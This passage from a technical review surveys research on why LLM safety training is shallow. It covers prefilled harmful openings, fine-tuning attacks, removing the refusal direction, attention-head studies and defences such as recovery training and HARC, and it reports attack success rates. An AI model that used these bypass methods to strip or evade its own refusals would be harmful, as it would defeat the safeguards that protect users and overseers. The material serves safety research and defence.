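Suppose only two next tokens were possible, one leading to a refusal and the other to an answer. At the first position, the safety-tuned model gives the refusing token a probability of 0.9 and the base model gives it 0.2. The divergence is $0.9\log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1\log(0.1/0.8)$, or 1.15. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the probability of turning to a refusal is 0.25 for the safety-tuned model and 0.2 for the base model, and the divergence is only 0.007. In this example, training has greatly changed how the model starts but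 hardly changed how it continues a harmful answer.

In the Llama and Gemma models, divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When Qi and colleagues trained a Llama model to behave differently deep into a harmful answer, the divergence there rose, so it hadn't been low only because the text had become predictable to any model.

If alignment is shallow, supplying the first words of the reply should get around it. People who run an open model can do this because they control the text that the model continues. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful output for 42.1% of requests. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty, so the first five had most of the effect. Even with forty tokens, the model avoided harmful output for 43% of requests, which seems to be more than strictly shallow alignment would predict.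 Safety training may not account for all of that 43%, because the base model also gave harmless replies to 31.4% of plain requests.

Shallow alignment can also explain some attacks that don't supply any of the reply's words. Optimised strings usually come from a search that maximises the probability of an affirmative opening, which is a much easier target than a complete harmful answer. Repeated sampling needs only one reply that happens not to open with a refusal, which may be why it worked so well for Chouldechova and colleagues.

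Further training on harmful examples also acts mostly on the opening of the reply. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the loss and its gradient were largest at the first few tokens. Six updates raised the share of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. They then changed the fine-tuning objective to keep the model's predictions close to their original values, tightly for the first five tokens and loosely after that. With this objective, the model trained on harmful examples gave harmful replies to 4.6% of requests, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. This experiment is better evidence that the opening tokens matter than the divergence measurements alone, because it intervened on those tokens.

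The restriction had little effect on useful learning in most of the tests. Llama learned to summarise dialogues almost as well as with ordinary fine-tuning, and its rate of harmful replies after this harmless training was 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics problems, it reached 37.4% accuracy, compared with 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Training a model to turn back

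Ordinary safety examples pair a harmful request with a refusal from the first word. Qi and colleagues created recovery examples, in which the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer come before the refusal. The penalty was

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}),$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the harmful start and $r$ the refusal. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gave an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 examples of this kind, mixed with ordinary instructions and the original model's own replies to them, so that its other behaviour would stay the same. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded.

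| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 supplied tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 supplied tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

After recovery training, the model remained nearly as helpful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model's replies, down from 51.8%. But optimised strings still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests, even though supplied openings almost never did. The strings must therefore do more than produce a compliant opening, perhaps by also making it harder for the model to switch to refusing. The model also remained vulnerable to further fine-tuning on harmful examples.

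The near-total protection against supplied openings is less surprising than it looks, because the training examples had the same form as the test. *INSEP* (2026), a defence designed mainly against people who remove a model's refusal direction, separates the training examples from the test more carefully. It trains the model to refuse after 86 affirmative openings in various tones and layouts, then tests it on different openings.

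### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data give a model no reason to learn to stop partway through a harmful answer, because people don't naturally write half of one and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so the scorer has nothing to penalise. In supervised fine-tuning, however, the penalty covers every token of a refusal, and it remains unclear why the later tokens teach the model so little.

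Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to the way language models continue text. They call a base model autoregressively consistent if, beyond some position in a reply, it always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for a small $\epsilon$. Once either a refusal or a harmful answer is under way, the text so far nearly determines each next token from such a model.

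This affects how much the model learns from each token. Under the penalty $-\log p$, the push on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, but gives a later word 0.98 once the refusal has begun. The push is then 0.95 on the first word and 0.02 on the later one, a nearly 50-fold difference. Safety fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to begin refusals, which it could already finish after pretraining.

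Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. Past the critical position, the gradient of the model's predictions is smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the logits. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is $0.14C$. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It also extends over many updates, because predictions that barely change at later positions remain confident, so the next update concentrates on the opening too.

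This may also explain why 256 recovery examples had such a large effect. After a harmful start, the model is very unlikely to refuse, so $1-p$ is large and each example can change the model a lot.

However, real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that the Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B base models gave to refusals and harmful answers. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, not near 1. They consider this high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, but at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is simply $C$ and implies no reduction. The theorem also requires the total change in the weights to be small, which by itself limits how far predictions can move at any position. The measurements therefore support the weaker claim that early tokens receive more of the update than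 later ones.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If a model tends to continue whatever has begun, refusal should also be able to fail after the opening. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting the first part of a harmful answer at a random point in a refusal and having the model continue. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat. One was trained further on plain refusals, another on refusals that followed a harmful opening, and the third on refusals that followed harmful text in the middle of another refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful outputs on HEx-PHI and the length of the harmful text in tokens.

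| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Mid-refusal, 25 | Mid-refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusal after a harmful opening | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusal after harmful text mid-refusal | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Having already begun to refuse did not protect the model trained on plain refusals. This is hard to explain if safety depends only on the first few words, but autoregressive consistency predicts it.

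In Lyu and colleagues' tests, recovery training still prevented well over half of the failures caused by harmful text in the middle of a refusal, although they conclude that it transfers poorly to this case. Qi and colleagues' original recipe might do better, because it varied the length of the harmful opening, which Lyu and colleagues fixed at 50 tokens. The training for the last row tried 32 insertion points for each example and used the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. It produced similar gains against mid-refusal text on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On Gemma, however, it protected less well than recovery training against harmful openings, with 29.2% harmful outputs after 100 tokens compared with 22.6%.

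Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot can't edit its reply this way, so the experiment matters mainly as evidence that the most recent text can outweigh a refusal already under way.

### Attention heads that continue and heads that refuse

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for attention heads that contribute to two tendencies that could compete inside the model, one to continue the text and one to refuse. They compared two prompts with the same harmful request and the same compliant phrase. When the phrase was inside the user's turn, the models usually refused. When it came after the tokens that close the user's turn, it became the start of the model's reply, and the attack succeeded much more often. Keeping the words the same helps isolate the effect of the phrase's position.

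The paper studied Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It looked for influential attention heads by copying one head's activation at a time between the refusing run and the jailbroken run, then measuring how far the output moved towards or away from the refusing run's output. Only a few heads had much effect, and in Llama these were mostly in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. The paper describes copying activations from the jailbroken run into the refusing one, but its formula gives influential heads high scores only if activations are copied in the opposite direction.

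Deng and colleagues then set the activation of each of the ten highest-ranked heads to zero. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak worked more often without it, and a continuation head if the jailbreak worked less often. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded against Llama when they multiplied the output of three heads by five or removed it.

| Benchmark | Unchanged | Safety heads × 5 | Safety heads removed | Continuation heads × 5 | Continuation heads removed |
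|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 34.0% | 64.2% | 11.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 38.0% | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% | 44.0% |

Removing three random heads changed these rates by at most one percentage point, so the choice of heads matters. The researchers sorted the heads by what happened when they removed them, so the direction of the removal results is partly predetermined. Amplifying the heads is a more independent test and supports the idea of competition, although multiplying an activation by five may push it well outside its normal range. Removing the continuation heads reduced success only modestly, which suggests that most of the tendency to continue lies elsewhere in the network. The replies were only 32 tokens long, so these results concern how answers begin.

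For Qwen, amplifying the two kinds of head again had opposite effects. The researchers also used this contrast to build a defence. They computed the logits once with safety heads amplified and once with continuation heads amplified, then added a multiple of the difference to the ordinary logits. The jailbreak's success rate fell from 36% to 9% on JailbreakBench and from 68% to 7% on MaliciousInstruct. With randomly chosen heads, it fell only to 30% and 67%. The defence also lowered Qwen's score on an instruction-following test from 72.5% to 61.6%.

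The safety heads seem to have different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model only to say whether a request was harmful. Scaling Llama's safety heads to zero cut the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads probably help it recognise harm. The same change left Qwen's rate at 97.1%, while amplifying the heads fivefold lowered it to 44.6%. The researchers suggest that Qwen's safety heads mainly produce refusals, which can interfere even with a question about harm.

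### What happens inside a model after a supplied opening

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) asked whether a model stops representing a request as harmful when someone supplies a compliant opening for its reply. Most experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, a short affirmative opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Refusals fell less on larger models, from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 15% on Phi-3 14B.

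The request still registers as harmful when the opening of the reply is supplied. At the last token of the prompt, a probe on the 1.5B model gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests that the model answered with the supplied opening. Harmful requests that it refused without that opening scored 0.966, and harmless ones scored 0.055. The harm score stays high partly by construction, because the supplied words come after that token and can't change its activation. But the high scores rule out the explanation that the model complied because it represented the requests as harmful only weakly.

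Harm still affected the outcome when the opening was less committal. Kwon found a noncommittal opening after which the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, and requests with higher harm scores were somewhat more likely to be refused. In a randomly chosen pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one had the higher score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. The signal of harm apparently makes refusal more likely, but a strong enough opening outweighs it.

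Refusal breaks down in the first half of the reply, which is the "first half" in the title, and Kwon found no single layer responsible. In layer 12 of the 1.5B model, Kwon added the harmfulness direction to activations over the supplied opening and the next 18 tokens. This restored refusal for 41% of requests. Changing only the first half worked about as well (42%), while changing only the second half restored refusal for just 6%, even at double strength. When Kwon left out the supplied opening and changed only the tokens the model had generated, refusal returned for at most 3%, so the supplied words seem to be where the change matters most. In a parallel test, the harmfulness direction restored 48% of refusals and random directions restored 14% on average, so some of the effect came from disturbing the model in any way.

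Removing any single attention head did not stop the same model from refusing plain harmful requests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the head study, because a model that refuses every plain request may need a much larger disturbance to change its behaviour than one an attack has already brought close to complying.

To test whether the opening keeps influencing the reply, Kwon stopped the early generated tokens from attending to it. The share of outputs with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%, while blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens left it at 50%. Refusals rose only from 3% to 24%, so many replies were neither refusals nor harmful instructions. Blocking attention to the opening also reduced harmful content in base models with no safety training, from 64% to 25% in the 1.5B model and from 68% to 30% in the 7B model. A supplied opening therefore seems to influence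 the reply mostly through ordinary text continuation, as Lyu and colleagues propose. Safety fine-tuning makes refusal slightly more likely once that influence weakens, though in the 7B chat model blocking attention removed the harmful content without bringing back refusals.

### How far this explains disguised requests

Shallow alignment best explains attacks that make the model begin its reply compliantly, including some of the prompts that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used to set instruction-following against refusal. A disguised request, such as one in the past tense, can get the model to start complying without asking for any particular opening. The model's tendency to continue can explain why it keeps answering, but it must have started because of how it processed the prompt. Kwon similarly argues that disguises and optimised strings weaken or move the signal of harm in the prompt,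 whereas a supplied opening leaves it intact. Kwon bases this claim more on argument and other people's research than on his or her own measurements.

Training a model to stop partway through a harmful answer might still protect it against disguised requests, because the answer often states plainly what the request concealed. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to recover from harmful text in the middle of a refusal, then tried several attacks using 200 harmful requests. The number that succeeded fell from 15 to 2 for a method that uses another model to write the prompts, from 11 to 2 for a similar method that refines them repeatedly, and from 69 to 5 for optimised strings. However, the original model already resisted most of the rewritten prompts, which left little room for improvement, and greater caution in general could have produced the same drop. A model that often answers disguised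 requests, as GPT-4o did with past-tense ones, would be a much better test.

Shallow alignment alone also can't explain why the same attack succeeds more often on some requests than on others. In the experiments by Deng and colleagues, one kind of supplied opening succeeded against Llama on 16% of AdvBench requests but 58% of MaliciousInstruct requests. Both tests used the same model with the same safety training, so the difference must come from the requests or from how the judge scored the replies. MaliciousInstruct includes fairly mild requests, such as how to gain someone's trust with false flattery. These may produce a weaker signal of harm, which would fit Kwon's result with the noncommittal opening, but the head study didn't measure that signal for each request.

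## How models represent harm and refusal, and what different jailbreaks do to each

Measuring how strongly a model represents a request as harmful requires a direction in its activations that corresponds to harm. Most researchers start from a 2024 experiment by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing this direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, notes that the experiment was in English and that later jailbreaks and defences build on it.

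The direction is a difference in means, the same subtraction that gave $(3, 4)$ in the earlier example with two numbers:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x).$$

Here $H$ is a set of harmful requests, $B$ is a set of harmless ones, and $h(x)$ is the activation for request $x$ at one chosen layer and token. If $\hat{r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, removing it means replacing each activation $h$ with

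$$h - (\hat{r}^{\top} h)\,\hat{r}$$

at every layer and token. To induce refusal, adding $r$ at a single layer is enough.

Chat models refuse nearly everything in $H$ and answer nearly everything in $B$. The two sets therefore differ in whether the model is about to refuse as well as in how harmful they are, and we can't tell from the subtraction which difference the direction represents.

### How many refusal directions there are

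Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by training instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

The tests covered seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Removing the trained direction was about as effective at producing harmful answers as removing the averaged one, and it did less damage to performance on other tasks. Gemma 2 9B normally scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its score fell to 52.8% without the averaged direction and 56.7% without the trained one.

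The same team then looked for whole sets of refusal directions. They trained perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ so that every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

would control refusal. Such a set is a cone. With $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, it covers a quarter of the plane and includes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model, although more of the directions inside a cone worked poorly as its dimension grew. In the Qwen2.5 family, the larger models held up better.

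Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers, so a cone of refusal directions doesn't prove that a model has several mechanisms for refusing. Suppose the activation is $(1, 1)$ and the next layer adds the first number to the second, which gives $(1, 2)$. If the first direction is removed before that layer, the output is $(0, 1)$, so the second number falls from 2 to 1 even though only the first was removed. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect between two perpendicular refusal directions. They therefore set a stricter test, under which removing one direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer.

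Several directions nearly passed the test and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together led to more harmful answers than removing one, and removing four or more led to more than removing the averaged direction. Removing several averaged directions from different layers did not have this effect.

This is fairly good evidence for more than one mechanism. However, Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced using the averaged direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

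Removing one direction is still enough to disable most refusals in many open models, but this doesn't show that it is the only direction with this effect or that a jailbreak has to act on it. Wollschläger and colleagues also optimised strings both to encourage a compliant opening and to reduce activation along one of the independent directions. The strings reduced it substantially and succeeded 36% of the time, so prompts can affect that direction too. Because the strings were optimised for both goals at once, the result doesn't show which one produced the successes.

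### Whether jailbreaks share a mechanism

If refusal usually depends on a few directions in a model's activations, very different jailbreaks might change those activations in similar ways. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery tested this in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024). For each kind of attack, they computed a vector for the typical shift it causes, then used that vector to counteract other kinds of attack.

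Vectors derived from one attack usually worked against others too. In most of the combinations of 14 vectors and 14 attacks, no jailbreak succeeded once the vector was applied. One exception was the vector from an attack that asks for an encyclopedia article, which left an attack that constrains the style of the reply with a 55% success rate. Ball and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks share a mechanism, making the model represent the request as less harmful.

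The vectors may also transfer because each contains a general shift towards complying, since every successful jailbreak ends with the model about to comply. Subtracting that shift would counteract any attack, however the attack had changed the signal of harm.

Zhao and colleagues raise this problem for a group of studies, including those by Ball and colleagues and by Jain and colleagues. In these studies, jailbreak prompts produced activations similar to those from harmless requests, which the researchers took to mean that the model represented the prompts as harmless. But if activations mostly reflect the coming reply, they could be similar only because the model is about to answer both kinds of prompt.

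### Harm at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's message with those at the last post-instruction token, just before the reply. The model has processed the whole request by the first of these tokens, so both can carry information about it. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct.

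They started from the observation that models refuse less when the post-instruction tokens are missing. On openly harmful requests, removing those tokens cut the refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3, from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2 and from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2. These rates count replies that contain common refusal phrases, so the other replies weren't necessarily harmful. For example, when asked about manipulating people, Llama 2 discussed stage magic. Still, the drop suggests that the models form much of their refusal while processing these template tokens.

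To find out what each token represents, Zhao and colleagues needed prompts on which harm and refusal come apart. They collected harmful requests that the models answered and harmless ones that the models refused. Llama 3, for instance, refused to explain how to "sever" one's employment with a company. They then scored each prompt's activation $h$ by

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}}),$$

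where each $\mu$ is the average activation for a group of ordinary cases. If the two cosines are 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.3 and the prompt belongs with the refused harmful requests.

At the last token of the user's message, the prompts grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last post-instruction token, they grouped by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the message grouped both the answered harmful requests and the refused harmless ones by harm in all three models.

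Most of the harmful requests that the models answered came from a third benchmark with milder categories, because the models refused almost everything in the other two. The milder content might partly explain why these requests looked harmless at the later token, but it can't explain why they looked harmful at the earlier one.

Zhao and colleagues average the score over all layers. They call the result at the first token the model's belief about harm, and the result at the second its belief about refusal. "Harmfulness score" and "refusal score" are more cautious terms, since each number only measures similarity to two averages.

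The difference in means at each token gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. On Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1. For comparison, activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction for refused requests and −0.14 for answered requests.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at the best layer, and the refusal direction 100% of the time. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a signal of harm feeds into refusal but isn't always enough to cause it.

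### Making "no" mean harmless

The harm and refusal directions can both cause refusals, so counting refusals can't distinguish their effects. Zhao and colleagues used a reply-inversion test to tell them apart. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Strengthening the harm direction should then make the model answer "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction should still make it answer "No".

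Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

Zhao and colleagues' main comparison didn't treat the two directions quite equally. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to every token, including those just before the reply, where it could push the model towards the word "No" regardless of how the model judged the request. They also tried applying the refusal direction only to the earlier tokens, and it had almost no effect. The harmfulness direction did change the answer when applied to those same tokens, which is strong evidence of a real difference between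 the two directions.

Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that models always represent harm and refusal separately. They had to reword the question for different models, because some ignored it and answered the original request.

### Different harms and one kind of refusal

How a model represents harm depends on the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in a set of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories. The refusal direction for the same category was closer to the others, with an average cosine of 0.89.

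These differences affected behaviour in the reply-inversion test. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hateful and violent requests made Qwen2 answer "No" to 100% of them. The direction for adult content worked just as well on the same requests, but the direction for political campaigning reached only 32%, and the average direction over all categories reached 52%. A jailbreak that disguises one kind of harm may therefore do little to disguise another. This could help explain why the same attack succeeds on some requests and fails on others, though Zhao and colleagues didn't compare jailbreak success by category.

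The same specificity limits Latent Guard, a safeguard built from the harmfulness score. It flags a prompt if the score is above zero, and needs only about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the averages. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations, the versions for Qwen2 and Llama 3 caught about a third of the unsafe messages, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, caught 47.2%. Latent Guard's Llama 2 version caught 72.7% but wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the safe messages.

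Adding a small number of sexual-content examples raised the Qwen2 version's accuracy on that category in another moderation set from 21.5% to 94.1%. The activations already contained the information needed to recognise this content, but the original averages didn't capture it.

Further training can also remove refusals without removing the signal of harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant replies. The models began answering new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. The direction from harmless to harmful requests at the last post-instruction token still induced refusal when added to the models' activations, although its effect weakened slightly with more training. Guo and colleagues also found that a signal to refuse survived ordinary fine-tuning.

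### What different attacks change

Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on jailbreaks that had already succeeded. Latent Guard flags any prompt with a positive harmfulness score, so its detection rate is also the share of these jailbreaks that still registered as harmful. For optimised strings, the rate was 100% on Llama 2, 91.0% on Llama 3 and 100% on Qwen2. For ready-made templates, such as elaborate role-play, it was 100% on both Llama models but 53.5% on Qwen2.

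For persuasion, the shares were lower on the Llama models, at 41.6% for Llama 2 and 65.0% for Llama 3. The share for Qwen2 was 75.0%. Persuasive wording therefore often led the model to represent the request as harmless, whereas strings mostly got it to answer requests it still represented as harmful. Latent Guard still caught far more of the persuasion attacks than Llama Guard 3, which caught 0% to 17.8%.

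Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, made a similar comparison with three other attacks, measuring harm and refusal at the same two tokens. In layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, each attack had a different effect:

- A role-play attack lowered the refusal direction's activity but left harmfulness intact.
- A rewriting attack, in which another model rephrases the request, pushed harmfulness below zero while the refusal direction stayed active.
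- A code-based attack, which hides the request in a programming task, lowered both, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

Chua and colleagues then looked for harm in the replies by averaging activations over the first 32 reply tokens and computing new directions from those averages. For this they used harmful replies they obtained by removing the refusal direction. Harmfulness and refusal were both high during replies to the role-play and rewriting attacks. During replies to the code-based attack, both were weaker but still distinguishable from their levels in harmless replies.

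Even when a harmful request doesn't trigger a model's refusal signal, the signal often appears once the model starts producing the harmful content. Chua and colleagues conclude that it comes too late to change the course of the reply, which fits the evidence that a model tends to continue what it has begun. However, they plotted each group of replies at the token where that group's signal peaked, which makes the signal look stronger than it would at a typical token. Their sample harmful reply also opens with a stock phrase of agreement and the harmless one doesn't, so the direction used to measure the signal may partly detect that opening.

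The table combines the two sets of results.

| Attack | Model | Harmfulness | Refusal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | Mostly intact | Usually lowered | Zhao and colleagues |
| Templates, including role-play | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Intact | Usually lowered | Zhao and colleagues |
| Templates, including role-play | Qwen2 7B | Intact in about half | Usually lowered | Zhao and colleagues |
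| Persuasion | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | Often reversed | Unclear | Zhao and colleagues |
| Role-play | Llama 3.1 8B | Intact | Lowered | Chua and colleagues |
| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | Reversed | Active | Chua and colleagues |
| Role-play and rewriting | Qwen2.5 7B | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Chua and colleagues |
| Code | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Lowered | Lowered | Chua and colleagues |

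Results on the Llama models largely agree that role-play leaves the signal of harm in place, while fluent rewording tends to remove it. This is evidence against a single mechanism for all jailbreaks, whether a weaker signal of harm, as Ball and colleagues suggest, or a weaker signal of refusal.

### Where the measurements disagree

Token position can account for the apparent conflict between Ball and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues. If studies measure harm just before the reply, any successful jailbreak will look harmless. Researchers don't agree on where to measure refusal either. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) measures it at the last token of the prompt on Qwen3 8B but at the fifth-last on Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama's usual template, the fifth-last token comes directly after the user's message, next to the token where Zhao and colleagues measure harm. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses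 Refusal* also contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it didn't refuse, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. Two papers that report a "refusal direction" may therefore have measured rather different things.

Layer might explain why the results of Zhao and colleagues differ from those of Chua and colleagues. Token position can't, because both groups used the same two tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and most distinct between layers 20 and 28. Zhao and colleagues got their strongest steering effects at layers 9 to 13, depending on the model, which is close to where the two directions are hardest to tell apart in this related model. The clean three-way pattern comes from a layer near the output, where Chua and colleagues didn't steer along the directions to check that they affect the reply.

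The rewriting attack shows why that check matters. If activity along the refusal direction determined whether Llama 3.1 refuses, the model should have refused the rewritten prompts, but the measurements come from successful jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction doesn't fit this case. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and the attack may have reduced activity along others. Alternatively, activity along the refusal direction at layer 27 may have little influence on the first word of the reply.

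The reversed harmfulness of the rewritten prompts is also hard to interpret. Chua and colleagues think the rewriting makes requests resemble educational or safety-related text, so the model represents them as even less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts. But the effect was strongest in the first and last few layers. The first layers have done little to combine the words of a request into an overall meaning, so a strong effect there may come from superficial features, such as how the rewritten message ends.

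Differences between models are harder to dismiss. On Qwen2.5 7B, role-play and rewriting both left moderate to high activity along the harmfulness and refusal directions, so neither attack clearly suppressed either one at the layer shown. But in another of Chua and colleagues' analyses, rewriting pushed harmfulness below zero on Qwen as well. The cosine similarity between Qwen's two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak like Llama's. Zhao and colleagues also found a difference between Qwen2 and Llama, with templates often removing the signal of harm in Qwen2. Only the code-based attack had the same effect on the prompt in both of Chua and colleagues' main models.

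### Training both signals to respond

Chua and colleagues' training method, also called HARC, offers a partial test of their diagnosis. If jailbreaks succeed because one signal is low while the other is still active, training a model to raise both on harmful requests should block them. For each harmful prompt, they added the penalty

$$\max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, 0.5 - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

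where each $p$ is the cosine between the activation at the relevant token and the direction in question. A prompt with $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.4$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = -0.1$ would incur a penalty of $0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7$, so training would mostly raise refusal. They applied a similar penalty during the reply, penalised activity along either direction on harmless prompts, and kept the model's predictions for harmless conversations close to the original.

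The table compares HARC with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The attack columns give a judge's average rating of harm, rescaled from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 could mean that half of the replies were fully harmful or that all of them were partly harmful, so the scores aren't success rates in the usual sense. Nested fiction means asking for harmful material inside a story within a story.

| Model and training | Rewriting | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code | Over-refusal |
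|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.245 | 0.350 | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.090 | 0.455 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.637 | 0.417 | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.090 | 0.505 | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 0.140 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.340 | 2.6% |

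HARC made both models more robust and less prone to over-refusal. Some of the benefit came from keeping predictions for harmless conversations stable. When Chua and colleagues kept that part but left out training on the directions, over-refusal on Llama still fell to 6.5%. But the average harm score over three of the attacks was 0.233 on Llama, compared with 0.120 for the full method, and 0.400 on Qwen, compared with 0.173. Training on the directions therefore clearly lowered the harm scores on both models.

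The evidence for also training on the reply is weaker. On Llama, training only at the prompt tokens gave the same average harm score as the full method, and on Qwen it gave a slightly better score of 0.147. The full method refused fewer harmless prompts, but on Llama the difference was one prompt in 250.

Scores improved least on the code-based attack. Chua and colleagues expected this, because code prompts barely activate either direction and training can only amplify a signal that is already there. The older problem of coverage could instead explain the result, since the training data may have contained too few prompts like these. Plain fine-tuning made the code scores worse on both models. Chua and colleagues suggest computing the directions from a set of prompts that includes some disguised as code, which might show whether a usable signal exists.

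The method also worked on larger models. On Llama 3.1 70B, the average harm score over all four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and on Qwen2.5 72B it fell from 0.523 to 0.148. The code-based attack was again the most successful, with scores of 0.242 on Llama and 0.438 on Qwen.

None of these attacks targeted the trained directions, so the scores may overstate how well HARC would resist an attacker who knew about it. HARC offers little protection against people who can change the weights. About 160 harmful training examples returned the 8-billion-parameter Llama to its original vulnerability, roughly as few as plain fine-tuning needed. Chua and colleagues attribute this to how little of the model HARC changes, which they also say is why it preserves the model's other abilities.

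## Suppression inside the network: safety features that are held down

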